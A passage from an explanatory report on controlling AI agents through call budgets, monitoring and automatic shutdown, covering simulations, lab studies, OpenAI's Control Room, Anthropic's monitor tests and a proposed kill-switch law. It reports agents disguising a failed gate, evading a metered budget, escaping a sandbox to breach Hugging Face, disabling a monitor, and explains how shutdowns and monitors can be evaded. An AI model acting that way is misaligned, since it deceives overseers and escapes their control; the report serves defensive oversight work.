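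The most direct evidence in any of these cases is what Schweidtmann's agents did when they couldn't pass a gate. They stopped and reported the problem in eight jobs and disguised it in one. Nine jobs are too few to estimate a rate, and other shortcuts may have gone unnoticed. But each job shows how an agent behaved when breaking a rule would have helped it finish, which most routine calls don't show. None of the published schedules uses such evidence to decide whether to raise a limit.

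The company with the battery-materials agent could do so by recording each time a publisher refuses the agent access to a paper, and whether the agent reports the refusal or looks for another way in. If the agent reported 20 refusals in a row, the company could be 95% confident that it evades no more than about 14% of them. This bound is loose and applies only to similar refusals. Before raising the limit, the company could tighten the bound by deliberately blocking more papers while the chemist watches.

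## Simulations and experiments with budgeted agents

Researchers have tested budgets in simulations, where scripted agents follow fixed rules, and in laboratory experiments, where AI models work on test tasks. No published study appears to compare similar agents with and without a daily call budget as they do ordinary work for real operators, so the available results show only what budgets do under conditions that researchers chose.

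### Spending rules in simulation

Mohammadi's example of fifty purchasing agents at a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure comes from a simulation with 1,000 time steps per run. In most steps, each agent has a one-in-2,000 chance of proposing a purchase, but a price alert raises the chance to one in 20 for 50 steps. On average, the agents propose about 24 purchases outside the alert and 125 during it. The median purchase costs about $15,000. The company can recover 75% of a purchase's value on average, so a $15,000 purchase exposes it to an average loss of $3,750.

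The shared ledger keeps one running total for all fifty agents. Before each purchase, it reserves 52% of the price, which covers the loss in 95% of cases, and it blocks any purchase that would take the total above $250,000. A $15,000 purchase reserves $7,800, so 32 of them fill the ledger. The actual losses on those 32 purchases would total $120,000 on average, which matches the simulation's result.

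| Control | Final exposure | Effect on purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each agent only | $600,000 | Allows every purchase |
| Circuit breaker that learns of losses at once | $257,500 | Stops all agents once losses reach $250,000 |
| Circuit breaker that learns of losses 50 steps late | $550,000 | Stops all agents, but after most of the harm |
| Shared ledger | $120,000 | Allows all routine purchases before the alert and 14% of those during it |

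The company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs with individual limits alone, but never with the ledger. The circuit breaker resembles an automatic shutdown triggered by losses, and it works almost as intended if losses are reported to it immediately. With a delay as long as the price alert's, it prevents only $50,000 of the $600,000. The ledger avoids this problem because it counts each purchase before the agent makes it.

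Individual limits also become less safe as the fleet grows. They are safe for ten agents, but exposure reaches about $2.4 million with 200 agents and $12 million with 1,000, while exposure under the ledger stays near $120,000. Mohammadi lists fixed shares of the total among the alternatives but gives no separate result for them. Dividing the total equally would give each of the fifty agents $5,000, which is too little to reserve for one median purchase.

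The ledger improves safety but also blocks useful work. During the alert, it blocked 86% of purchases, although each made sense by itself. The budget was gone by then, so routine purchases also had to wait for the next period. When Mohammadi added an authority that could approve up to 50 extra purchases per period, 93% of the later work went ahead, but this added $75,000 in exposure. Halving the budget still let through 93% of routine purchases, while doubling it led to excessive losses in 33% of runs.

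An attacker can also exploit budget resets. In one test, an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small orders. The individual limits allowed all of it, and the ledger allowed $459,000. But when the attacker spread a campaign over three budget periods, the resets let 72% of it through.

These results depend on correct prices. When the ledger reserved half the right amount, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. When it reserved four times too much, only 5% of the proposed value went through. An operator would quickly notice that the ledger was reserving too much, but might not notice that it was reserving too little until the losses arrived. Prices that were correct for ordinary days also failed when the event that triggered the purchases made those purchases harder to reverse. When the recoverable share fell from 75% to 25% during the alert, exposure exceeded the tolerance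 in 59% of runs. Updating the prices five steps into the alert reduced this to 39%, but updating them after ten steps didn't help.

Mohammadi acknowledges that the simulation makes the ledger look safer than it might be in practice, because it constructs the prices instead of estimating them from experience. Leaving out refunds makes lost work look worse. The study is good evidence that individual limits don't add up to a company-wide limit, but its dollar figures apply only to the simulated company.

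*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler rule that let a program spend at most $10 per data request and $100 per day. A script sent the requests, and no real money changed hands. Across six scenarios, the budget reduced total spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400.

Uddin and colleagues report a success rate of 52.8% for legitimate requests with the budget. This is the plain average of the rates in the six scenarios, which differ in size. The same average without the budget was 66.7%. When every request counts equally, the success rate with the budget is about 46%. Two of the scenarios consist of attacks, in which every request should fail. The attacks failed equally often with and without the budget, because other checks caught them.

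The entire saving came from two scenarios. In the "normal" scenario, the program made 20 requests at $10 each, and the budget refused the last ten. In the "overspending" scenario, it made 15, and the budget refused five. The budget therefore blocked more requests in the normal scenario than in the overspending one. Each refusal saved exactly $10, so the 27.3% saving depends on how many requests the researchers chose to send. The company saved $150, but if the refused requests were useful rather than the product of a faulty loop, it went without fifteen pieces of data that it had been willing to buy. Uddin and colleagues call the budget a safety mechanism for autonomous agents, but spending was the only harm it reduced in their tests.

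### Agents that know their budget

An agent that knows about a limit can change its behaviour before the limit stops it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, using two small versions of the Qwen3.5 model. In their main test, the agent completes everyday requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. At every step, the agent receives a message showing its total and remaining budget in steps, tokens or API calls.

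Telling the models their budget was not enough to make them work well within it. Before any extra training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19%. Without a cutoff, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. Lamb and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of search agents by Liu and colleagues. *Budget-aware tool-use enables effective agent scaling* found that a bigger tool-call budget did not improve results by itself. Telling large models how much budget remained helped when the agents also had strategies for planning and checking their work.

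Lamb and colleagues then trained the models with different penalties for overspending. A reward of −1 for any attempt that exceeded the budget, even if the agent completed the task, generally produced the best compliance. But these agents' success rate was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for agents that earned nothing for overspending. The researchers suggest that the harsher penalty makes agents hesitate near the limit. No method produced perfect compliance in every setting, so an operator can't replace a hard limit with training.

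The trained agents also learned to fit more work into each step. Under a limit of ten steps, they made about 1.9 API calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 under a limit of 32. An agent trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step at any budget. Ten steps could therefore mean ten calls from one agent and 19 from another. Fitting more calls into each step is useful if the operator pays per step, but it makes a step limit less effective at restricting outside actions. When the researchers budgeted API calls directly, the number of calls depended mainly on the task's difficulty and changed little with the stated allowance.

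Larger models also misjudge their budgets. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours and 5 million tokens to process a very large set of items, with output tokens counting double and stored input counting a tenth. They ran ten models twice on each of three tasks. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time and knew that using it up would end the run. Even so, 21 of the 60 runs hit the token limit, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file. In one run, GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, started a script that sent thousands of items to the model, and ran out soon afterwards.

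Stopping these runs sometimes destroyed valuable work. When Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the limit and included the new results, Opus 5's average score at recognising AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But most of the weak results had other causes. The number of runs that scored clearly below the same model answering items one at a time fell only from 48 to 47.

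An agent that stops early may not have finished its task. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read a shortened display of a file with 2.6 million entries, concluded that the file had only 49, and stopped after answering those. It had used about 1% of its budget. An operator who saw only the low usage could mistake this for efficiency.

A smaller experiment suggests that a budget may also affect how honestly an agent behaves. The Inverted Passion blog post *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes two agents in a world simulated by another AI model. Both had instructions to earn money by any means and a warning that they would "die" if they ran out of tokens. The agent that believed it had 10,000 tokens left combined its tool calls, abandoned ideas that would use many tokens and repeatedly reminded itself to stay within the law. The one with a million explored more widely and invented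 an identity for a job site. Each budget was tested only once, so the difference could easily be chance. Both agents also concluded that their world was simulated, which may have affected what they were willing to do.

### How performance changes with the budget

If a smaller budget makes an agent less capable, it may prevent some kinds of harm that the agent could otherwise cause. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this for computer-security tasks in the laboratory. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), it gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In symbols, the success rate p with a budget of T tokens is roughly

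p(T) = p(T₀) + b × log₂(T/T₀),

where T₀ is any starting budget within the tested range and b is the gain from each doubling.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. The formula then gives the following curve for this model.

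| Tokens per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 4 million | 10% |
| 8 million | 16% |
| 16 million | 21% |
| 32 million | 27% |
| 50 million | 30% |

Cutting the budget therefore reduces performance much less than proportionally. Halving it from 50 million tokens to 25 million lowers the success rate from 30% to about 25%. To halve the success rate, the operator would have to cut the budget to about 7 million tokens, one-seventh of the original. An ordinary task that needs 10 million tokens would then be impossible.

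The curve has a different shape for other kinds of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with five attempts per task under each condition. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), which presents these results, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks and about 22% on maths and academic tasks, although one of the maths and academic sets stopped at 5 million. On health questions, every model levelled off within the usual budget of about 16,000 tokens. AISI finds that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

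A long task can be impossible to complete below a certain budget. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, but Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million. Across two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A later model, Mythos Preview, also kept improving up to AISI's limit of 100 million. A cap of 10 million might therefore have prevented a complete attack while still allowing the early steps, which could also do damage.

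A limit on each task rules out the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that takes a person one minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. It also measures how long a security task can be, in human working time, for a model to still succeed 80% of the time. For the best models, a twentyfold increase in budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, raises this length about sevenfold, from roughly two hours to 14.

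How much an agent can do with a fixed budget also depends on the model. AISI reports that on the corporate network, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, compared with 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An operator who switched from the older model to the newer one and kept the same limit would have allowed almost six times as much progress. However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of AISI's tasks.

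Daily limits that look small in calls or dollars can be large enough for such work. If an agent sends and receives an average of 60,000 tokens per call, the battery-materials company's lowest limit, 500 calls a day, could supply 30 million tokens, as many as the simulated attack required. That average is plausible because McFadyen and colleagues' program lets the record of a task grow to 130,000 tokens before summarising it. The bill might not attract attention either, since attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60.

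These laboratory conditions generally favour the agents. In the security tests, agents received automatic feedback on whether they had succeeded, so they could try again after a failure. AISI also acknowledges that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones. However, the researchers used simple, general methods to help the models use large budgets, and a determined attacker might do better.

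Limits on messages or time can have similar effects. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, comes closest to measuring a call budget. Most models improved greatly as the limit rose from 15 messages to 30 and then 50, though GPT models tended to level off earlier. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that giving programming agents more time removed nearly all failures caused by running out of time for most combinations of model and software. The remaining tasks stayed unsolved, so tightening the time limit would reduce what the agent could do only if it made the agent run out of time again.

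A tight budget might hinder attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more offensive security tasks when they could spend more money and tokens, while extra spending did not meaningfully improve results on a set of defensive investigations. If this held generally, an operator of defensive agents could set a low limit without losing much useful work. But the study used only one set of tasks of each kind, and the gains from extra spending varied widely among the offensive tasks.

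### A run outside the metered budget

All these results assume that the agent's work stays inside the budget. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory case in which it didn't. AI agents ran experiments to improve other models, with $500 per run for training, testing and generating data. A central service checked the remaining budget before each call. Soon after starting one run, Opus 5 found a way to use models outside the metered budget and made 15 successful requests, which used about 102,000 tokens, worth $0.06.

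A separate AI agent monitoring the run reported the requests to the researchers, who then stopped the run. The monitored agent had not submitted any work, and Meng and colleagues left the run out of their results. They don't report how long the monitor or the researchers took.

The $0.06 is about 1/8,000 of the budget, so counting these requests would barely have moved the agent toward its limit. The requests also broke a rule about which models the agent could use to generate data, and a monitor could recognise that violation from a handful of calls. A shortage of money does not explain the agent's behaviour, since the run had barely begun.

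The case shows that a capable agent can go outside a budget without anyone telling it to, but not how often this happens. Meng and colleagues describe no similar evasion in the 41 other runs they report. However, they would know only about cases that their monitor or later audits detected, and most of those runs used different models or tasks.

Other results from Meng and colleagues suggest that agents often have no practical need to exceed a budget. They repeated four runs with $1,000 instead of $500. Three scored higher, two of them by less than three percentage points, and none used the whole allowance. In the fourth, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 but scored six percentage points lower. With only one run in each condition, chance could explain any of these differences.

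### Tools that keep working after the budget is spent

An agent can also do far more work than its budget suggests, without breaking any rule, if it uses the budget to build a tool that processes all the items instead of calling a model for each one. Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether agents could do this. They gave each agent between 2.6 million and 5.6 million items, far too many to send to the model individually. The agent could write a program, train a small model or combine the two.

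One task was to judge how well products matched shoppers' searches, for 2.62 million search-product pairs. Opus 5 built tools that cost an average of $26.28 and scored 0.499 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking Opus 5 about each pair separately would have cost an estimated $17,273 and scored about 0.609, so the tools retained 82% of the quality at about 1/657 of the cost. On another task, extracting product details from 4.77 million entries, Opus 5's tools retained over 95% of the quality at about 1/889 of the cost.

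Most agents did much worse. Of the 60 runs, 31 did worse than a simple training script that used the same number of tokens without an agent making decisions. GLM 5.3 Flash averaged close to Opus 5's result for less than $1 per run, while GPT 5.6 Sol spent about $12 and did little better than uninformative answers. An operator can't assume that an agent will succeed at building such a tool, or that a more expensive model will build a better one.

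When an agent succeeds, the number of model calls no longer indicates how much work it has done. Sonthalia and colleagues note that, once built, the tools almost never used any of the agent's model tokens. At one call per pair, the shopping task would take 2.62 million calls, or about three and a half years at 2,000 calls a day. An agent that built a tool finished the task in at most ten hours on a budget of fewer than two tokens per pair, and its log of model calls would look like that of a modest programming task.

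The tools in this experiment only classified text or extracted information from it, so the results don't show how well an agent could automate harmful actions. But a program that sends messages or changes records could likewise keep running without calling a model. A limit on model calls alone would restrict the effort of building the program but not how often it acts. A limit on all outside calls would still apply if the program's calls had to go through the same counter as the agent's. A program that worked only on the operator's own files might make no outside calls, in which case the operator would have to limit how many files it could change. The automatic shutdown would have to end any programs the agent had started as well as the agent itself.

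## Monitoring and automatic shutdown at AI laboratories

A call budget stops an agent only after it has made a fixed number of calls. To stop a misbehaving agent sooner, an operator has to notice the misbehaviour, decide that it justifies stopping the agent, and then stop it. AI laboratories face this problem with their own research agents, and OpenAI has published the most detail about its approach.

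### From observation to stop

An operator has to decide what to monitor, what raises an alarm, who or what triggers a shutdown, what the shutdown stops, and who may restart the work. In the battery-materials example, an attempt to use a colleague's password raised the alarm, and the shutdown ended the agent's process without human approval. The company would still have to decide who could restart the agent.

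That stop depended on a judgement about the agent's behaviour, while a stop at call 500 depends only on a count. A judgement can stop a harmless agent or miss a harmful one, but it can also stop an agent at its first bad call. Before restarting an agent that reached its call limit, the operator has to decide whether the task deserves more calls, whereas after a stop for bad behaviour it has to find out what the agent did and whether it would do it again.

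OpenAI gives an example of misbehaviour that a count would miss. The company had told a research model to post an experiment's results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions called for posting results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and it posted them there. A monitor could recognise the problem only if it had access to the original instruction.

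Some rules combine the two approaches by counting suspicious events. For example, the circuit breaker in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* stops an agent after repeated failed repairs to the same object. Someone has to decide which events to count, but they can do so in advance.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, the month after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI described its monitoring in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Its monitors examine a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), its tool actions and the sequence of its activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security. The company is also adding tripwires, which are traps that reveal an intruder, and sensors on its machines.

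OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies concerning activity. The most severe alarms, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and the staff can end the experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule matters most when the evidence is unclear, because staff who are still unsure after half an hour must pause the work. An alarm without such a rule may change little. Greg Casar (2026), a congressman who questioned OpenAI about the July attack, complained that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let evaluations continue each time. OpenAI says that after the second alarm it blocked one route of attack and rebuilt the affected server before resuming.

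In August, the pause still depended on someone answering the page. OpenAI was working on a way to terminate evaluations if staff didn't respond within a short time. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company also set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" and promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. For its Astra models, it also requires monitoring for all other tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. A call counter needs almost no computing.

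A laboratory can limit the cost of monitoring by reserving its most thorough checks for suspicious cases. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes layered checks of this kind at OpenAI. Probes first look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models then review its reasoning and use of tools. Investigative agents can read the complete record and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

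OpenAI replayed the July activity through the expanded system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and had used that knowledge to improve the monitors in its investigation. A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the open internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later.

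### Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that can stop its research jobs without waiting for a person. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks these jobs and can cut off their access to models. Raj (2026) explains the steps in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job gets an ID from Control Room when it starts. The job sends this ID with every request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks that the job still has permission. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The engine then rejects any further requests from that job.

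The refusals begin at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The delay comes from a cache, which stores permissions temporarily so that the engines don't have to check every request with Control Room. A job can therefore keep using a stored permission briefly after Control Room withdraws it. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room provides much of the automatic shutdown that OpenAI was aiming for in August. In early September, shutdown still depended on people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). By November, a monitor could either raise an alarm or pause a job directly, depending on the risk, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control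 Room to terminate jobs or how many false alarms have led to interventions. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the decision OpenAI has handed over to its monitors.

The exposure formula shows how much an automatic stop could help. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls a minute and a monitor takes 15 minutes to detect that it is misbehaving, as in the September case. If staff then use their full 30 minutes and Control Room takes 35 seconds to stop the agent, it makes about 2,280 calls. A budget of 2,000 would have stopped it slightly sooner. If the monitor triggers the stop automatically, the agent makes about 780 calls. Eliminating the 35 seconds would prevent only 29 of those calls, so any further reduction has to come mainly from faster detection.

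Control Room is also designed to fail closed. If it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again. This protects the mechanism that carries out the stop, but not the monitor that orders it. Monitors can also fail, as Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*. An operator could apply the same principle to the monitor by letting a job continue only while its monitor keeps signaling that it is working.

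When OpenAI announced Control Room, the system already covered all of its frontier-model research, and the company was extending it to other research. OpenAI uses separate systems to take down models that serve customers. The Insider's report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the company continually checks for models running outside Control Room, because the system could not stop them.

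### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can detect sabotage than on shutting agents down automatically, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The company's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes automated monitoring that can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert people. Stalling one action interrupts less work than pausing a whole job, but it helps only if the monitor recognises the risk before the action takes effect.

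Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. It caught each of the other 12 between one and nine times, so the average chance of catching an attack in a single trial was between 23% and 47%. Axios reports that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. If this refers to the same test, it must mean that the monitoring caught half of the attacks at least once. Ordinary faults may be easier to detect than attacks designed to test a monitor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

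Google appears to have published no comparable account of who stops its internal agents, or how quickly, which fits a wider pattern. A year before OpenAI published its rule, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI developers had no consistent approach to escalating risks and that there was no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The paper recommended well-defined procedures and regular exercises. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is such a threshold, though it applies only within one company.

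### Ten false alarms for each true one

Even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of which is harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day, it will almost always flag the harmful session, but it will also flag about ten harmless ones on average.

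If p is the share of sessions that are harmful, s the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is true is

q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

In the example, q is about 9%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of harmful sessions and the false alarm rate, if the monitor still catches 99% of harmful sessions.

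| Harmful sessions among 10,000 a day | Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 50% |
| 1 every ten days | 0.1% | 10 | 1% |

As the agents become safer, each alarm is less likely to be true. If harmful sessions become ten times rarer, staff still receive ten false alarms a day but see a true one only about every ten days. They may start dismissing alarms without checking them closely. Checking the original 11 alarms a day, at up to 30 minutes each, would also take up to five and a half hours.

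Whether to stop a session automatically depends on the costs of both kinds of mistake. Let L be the harm that an immediate stop would prevent in a harmful session, compared with waiting for a person to decide, and let C be the cost of stopping a harmless one. An automatic stop is worthwhile if

qL > (1 − q)C.

When q is 9%, L has to be at least about ten times C for stopping a session to be worthwhile. Terminating a harmless session might waste $20 of work, while pausing it might cost only $1 because it can resume where it left off. Terminating at every alarm would then be worthwhile only if an immediate stop prevented at least $202 of harm in a harmful session, whereas pausing would be worthwhile from about $10. An operator can therefore pause on weak evidence and terminate only after further checks, unless the possible harm is very large.

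A second check can also make alarms more credible. Suppose a slower reviewer confirms 95% of the true alarms and clears 90% of the false ones. That leaves about one false alarm and 0.94 true alarms a day, so almost half of the remaining alarms are true. However, the reviewer also wrongly clears one in 20 of the harmful sessions that the first monitor flagged. The second check helps less if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the first monitor, which is likely if both use the same model.

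The operator can also limit how much of the system each alarm shuts down. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software firm Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Halting one request is enough if an agent misreads an instruction, while the theft of an administrator's credential might justify halting the whole account.

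Like a hard limit, a pause can interrupt a change halfway. If an agent pauses after moving 400 of 1,000 customer records to a new database, it can finish the move once staff have cleared the alarm. If they terminate it instead, somebody has to work out which records it moved. For less severe alarms, the operator could let the agent finish the group of related changes it is making before it pauses, unless those changes caused the alarm.

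### What a complete stop has to cover

Shutting down an AI agent's process may not stop its work. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving laboratory, where an AI agent chooses which chemical samples to measure and interprets the results. In a test, a researcher approved limits on the samples, the method and the number of injections (one injection is one measurement), and also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. The agent once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

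The agent runs intermittently. A background program, which Liu and colleagues call a watcher, checks for new results and wakes the agent when one arrives. The agent then reads the saved record of the experiment and carries on, so the work can continue after the software restarts. If somebody killed only the agent's process, the next result could wake it again. The instrument's queue holds up to 20 runs, so a full queue would keep producing results for five hours if each run took 15 minutes, as the researchers assumed in their simulations.

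The laboratory's emergency stop therefore refuses new submissions from the agent and holds back the watcher's wake-ups until a person deliberately releases the stop. It overrides the approved limits and the agent's permission to act. However, Liu and colleagues never used the stop during the physical experiment, so they have not shown that it works as designed.

The laboratory's other checks did operate, refusing or deferring 12 requests during the experiment, in which the agent made 465 tool calls. One refusal stopped the agent from taking a measurement before the researcher gave permission, and three stopped it from repeating an identical call, which could have become a loop. None of these checks required judging the agent's intentions.

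The injection limit was easier to get around, at least for people. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20, the researcher raised it to 30 to measure every sample. The software had no way to amend an approved limit, so the change went straight into the experiment's record, outside the approval process. Another 12 injections took place outside the approved experiment and didn't count towards the limit. An emergency stop would be similarly weak if somebody could release it by editing a record, so the operator should restrict who can do this and log every release.

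Other agents may have more ways to continue than this one did. A complete stop has to cover all of them.

| What could continue | What the stop has to do |
|---|---|
| Queued jobs | Cancel them or hold them for a person to review |
| Scheduled restarts and wake-ups | Block them until a person releases the stop |
| Sub-agents (helpers that the agent has started) | Stop each of them, including any running under another ID |
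| Programs the agent has started | End them on every machine where they run |
| Credentials | Revoke those the agent received, created or found |

Control Room covers part of this list. It refuses a terminated job's requests to any model the job uses, and it doesn't rely on the job's own code to comply. This matters because, as Somani and colleagues report, researchers have found that advanced models show early signs of abilities, such as deception and self-preservation, that could help them evade human control. But CIOL notes that the underlying research process may keep running after Control Room cuts it off from the models. It could then still use any outside service it had a valid credential for.

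MuleSoft's product addresses this weakness by blocking the credentials an agent needs. The company claims that this stops the agent even if it tries to evade the shutdown. Blocking a credential can disable other programs that use it, so an operator should give each agent its own credentials. The operator should also record any credentials the agent creates, since it can't revoke those it doesn't know about.

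The decision to restart should depend on what has changed since the stop. After the September case, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, which removed the route the model had used.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to halt a model's operations, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the system down completely.

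Depending on the severity of the threat, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to throttle a model, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down. Throttling here means restricting a dangerous model's capabilities, not slowing an agent that is close to its spending limit. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers, including a loss of control, an AI system's attempts to hide its capabilities or evade a shutdown, and conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

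Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The battery-materials company would have no duties under the bill, although the provider of its model might.

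The bill would do little to speed up the first response to an incident. At 50 calls a minute, an agent could make more than a million calls in the 15 days the bill allows for a report. The companies would still need their own monitors and automatic shutdowns for fast-moving incidents. The government's power would matter more if a company refused to stop a system or wanted to restart it too soon.

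The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wants companies rather than any government to keep control of such a kill switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers a kill switch insufficient and wants continuous automated monitoring. The European Commission already has a similar power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, according to The Next Web.

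On 26 November 2026, the American bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take office on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Brett Guthrie, a Republican representative, also supports requiring a kill switch. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that he hopes for bipartisan AI legislation in the same period.

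## Incident reports and what a budget would have changed

Estimating what a daily budget would have changed in a real incident requires knowing the normal and peak levels of activity, how long it took someone to notice, which limits were in force, and what ended the incident. Few incident reports give all of this information, and any estimate also assumes that the budget would have worked as designed.

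### A stolen key and a bill of $82,314

A developer at a three-developer startup in Mexico reported on Reddit that someone had used the startup's stolen key to run up $82,314 in Google charges on 11 and 12 February 2026, mostly for two Gemini models. The developer put the startup's normal spending on Google services at about $180 a month. Techzine repeats the story from The Register.

No limit stopped the charges before they reached about $82,000. According to a forum discussion, the developers deleted the exposed keys and disabled access to Gemini after discovering the theft. If those steps ended the misuse, the developers noticed it within two days. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that, according to the developers, Google has not offered to adjust the bill.

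By a rough estimate, a daily hard limit would have prevented more than 99% of the loss. The startup normally spent about $6 a day. If it had set a limit of $60 a day, the thief, who spent about $29 a minute on average, would have reached it in just over two minutes. Over two calendar days, the thief could have spent $120. Even if the limit had taken effect ten minutes late each day, the total would have been about $690.

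A limit on the rate of spending would have helped much less. The thief spent an average of $286 every ten minutes, so this account can't have been under the $200 ten-minute limit that Google now applies to some customers in its higher tiers. That limit alone would still have allowed $57,600 of spending in 48 hours.

The daily limit would have had to be in the startup's Google account, because the thief could call Google without going through the startup's own program. It would also have blocked the startup's own calls for most of both days, a small loss compared with a bill equal to 38 years of its normal spending.

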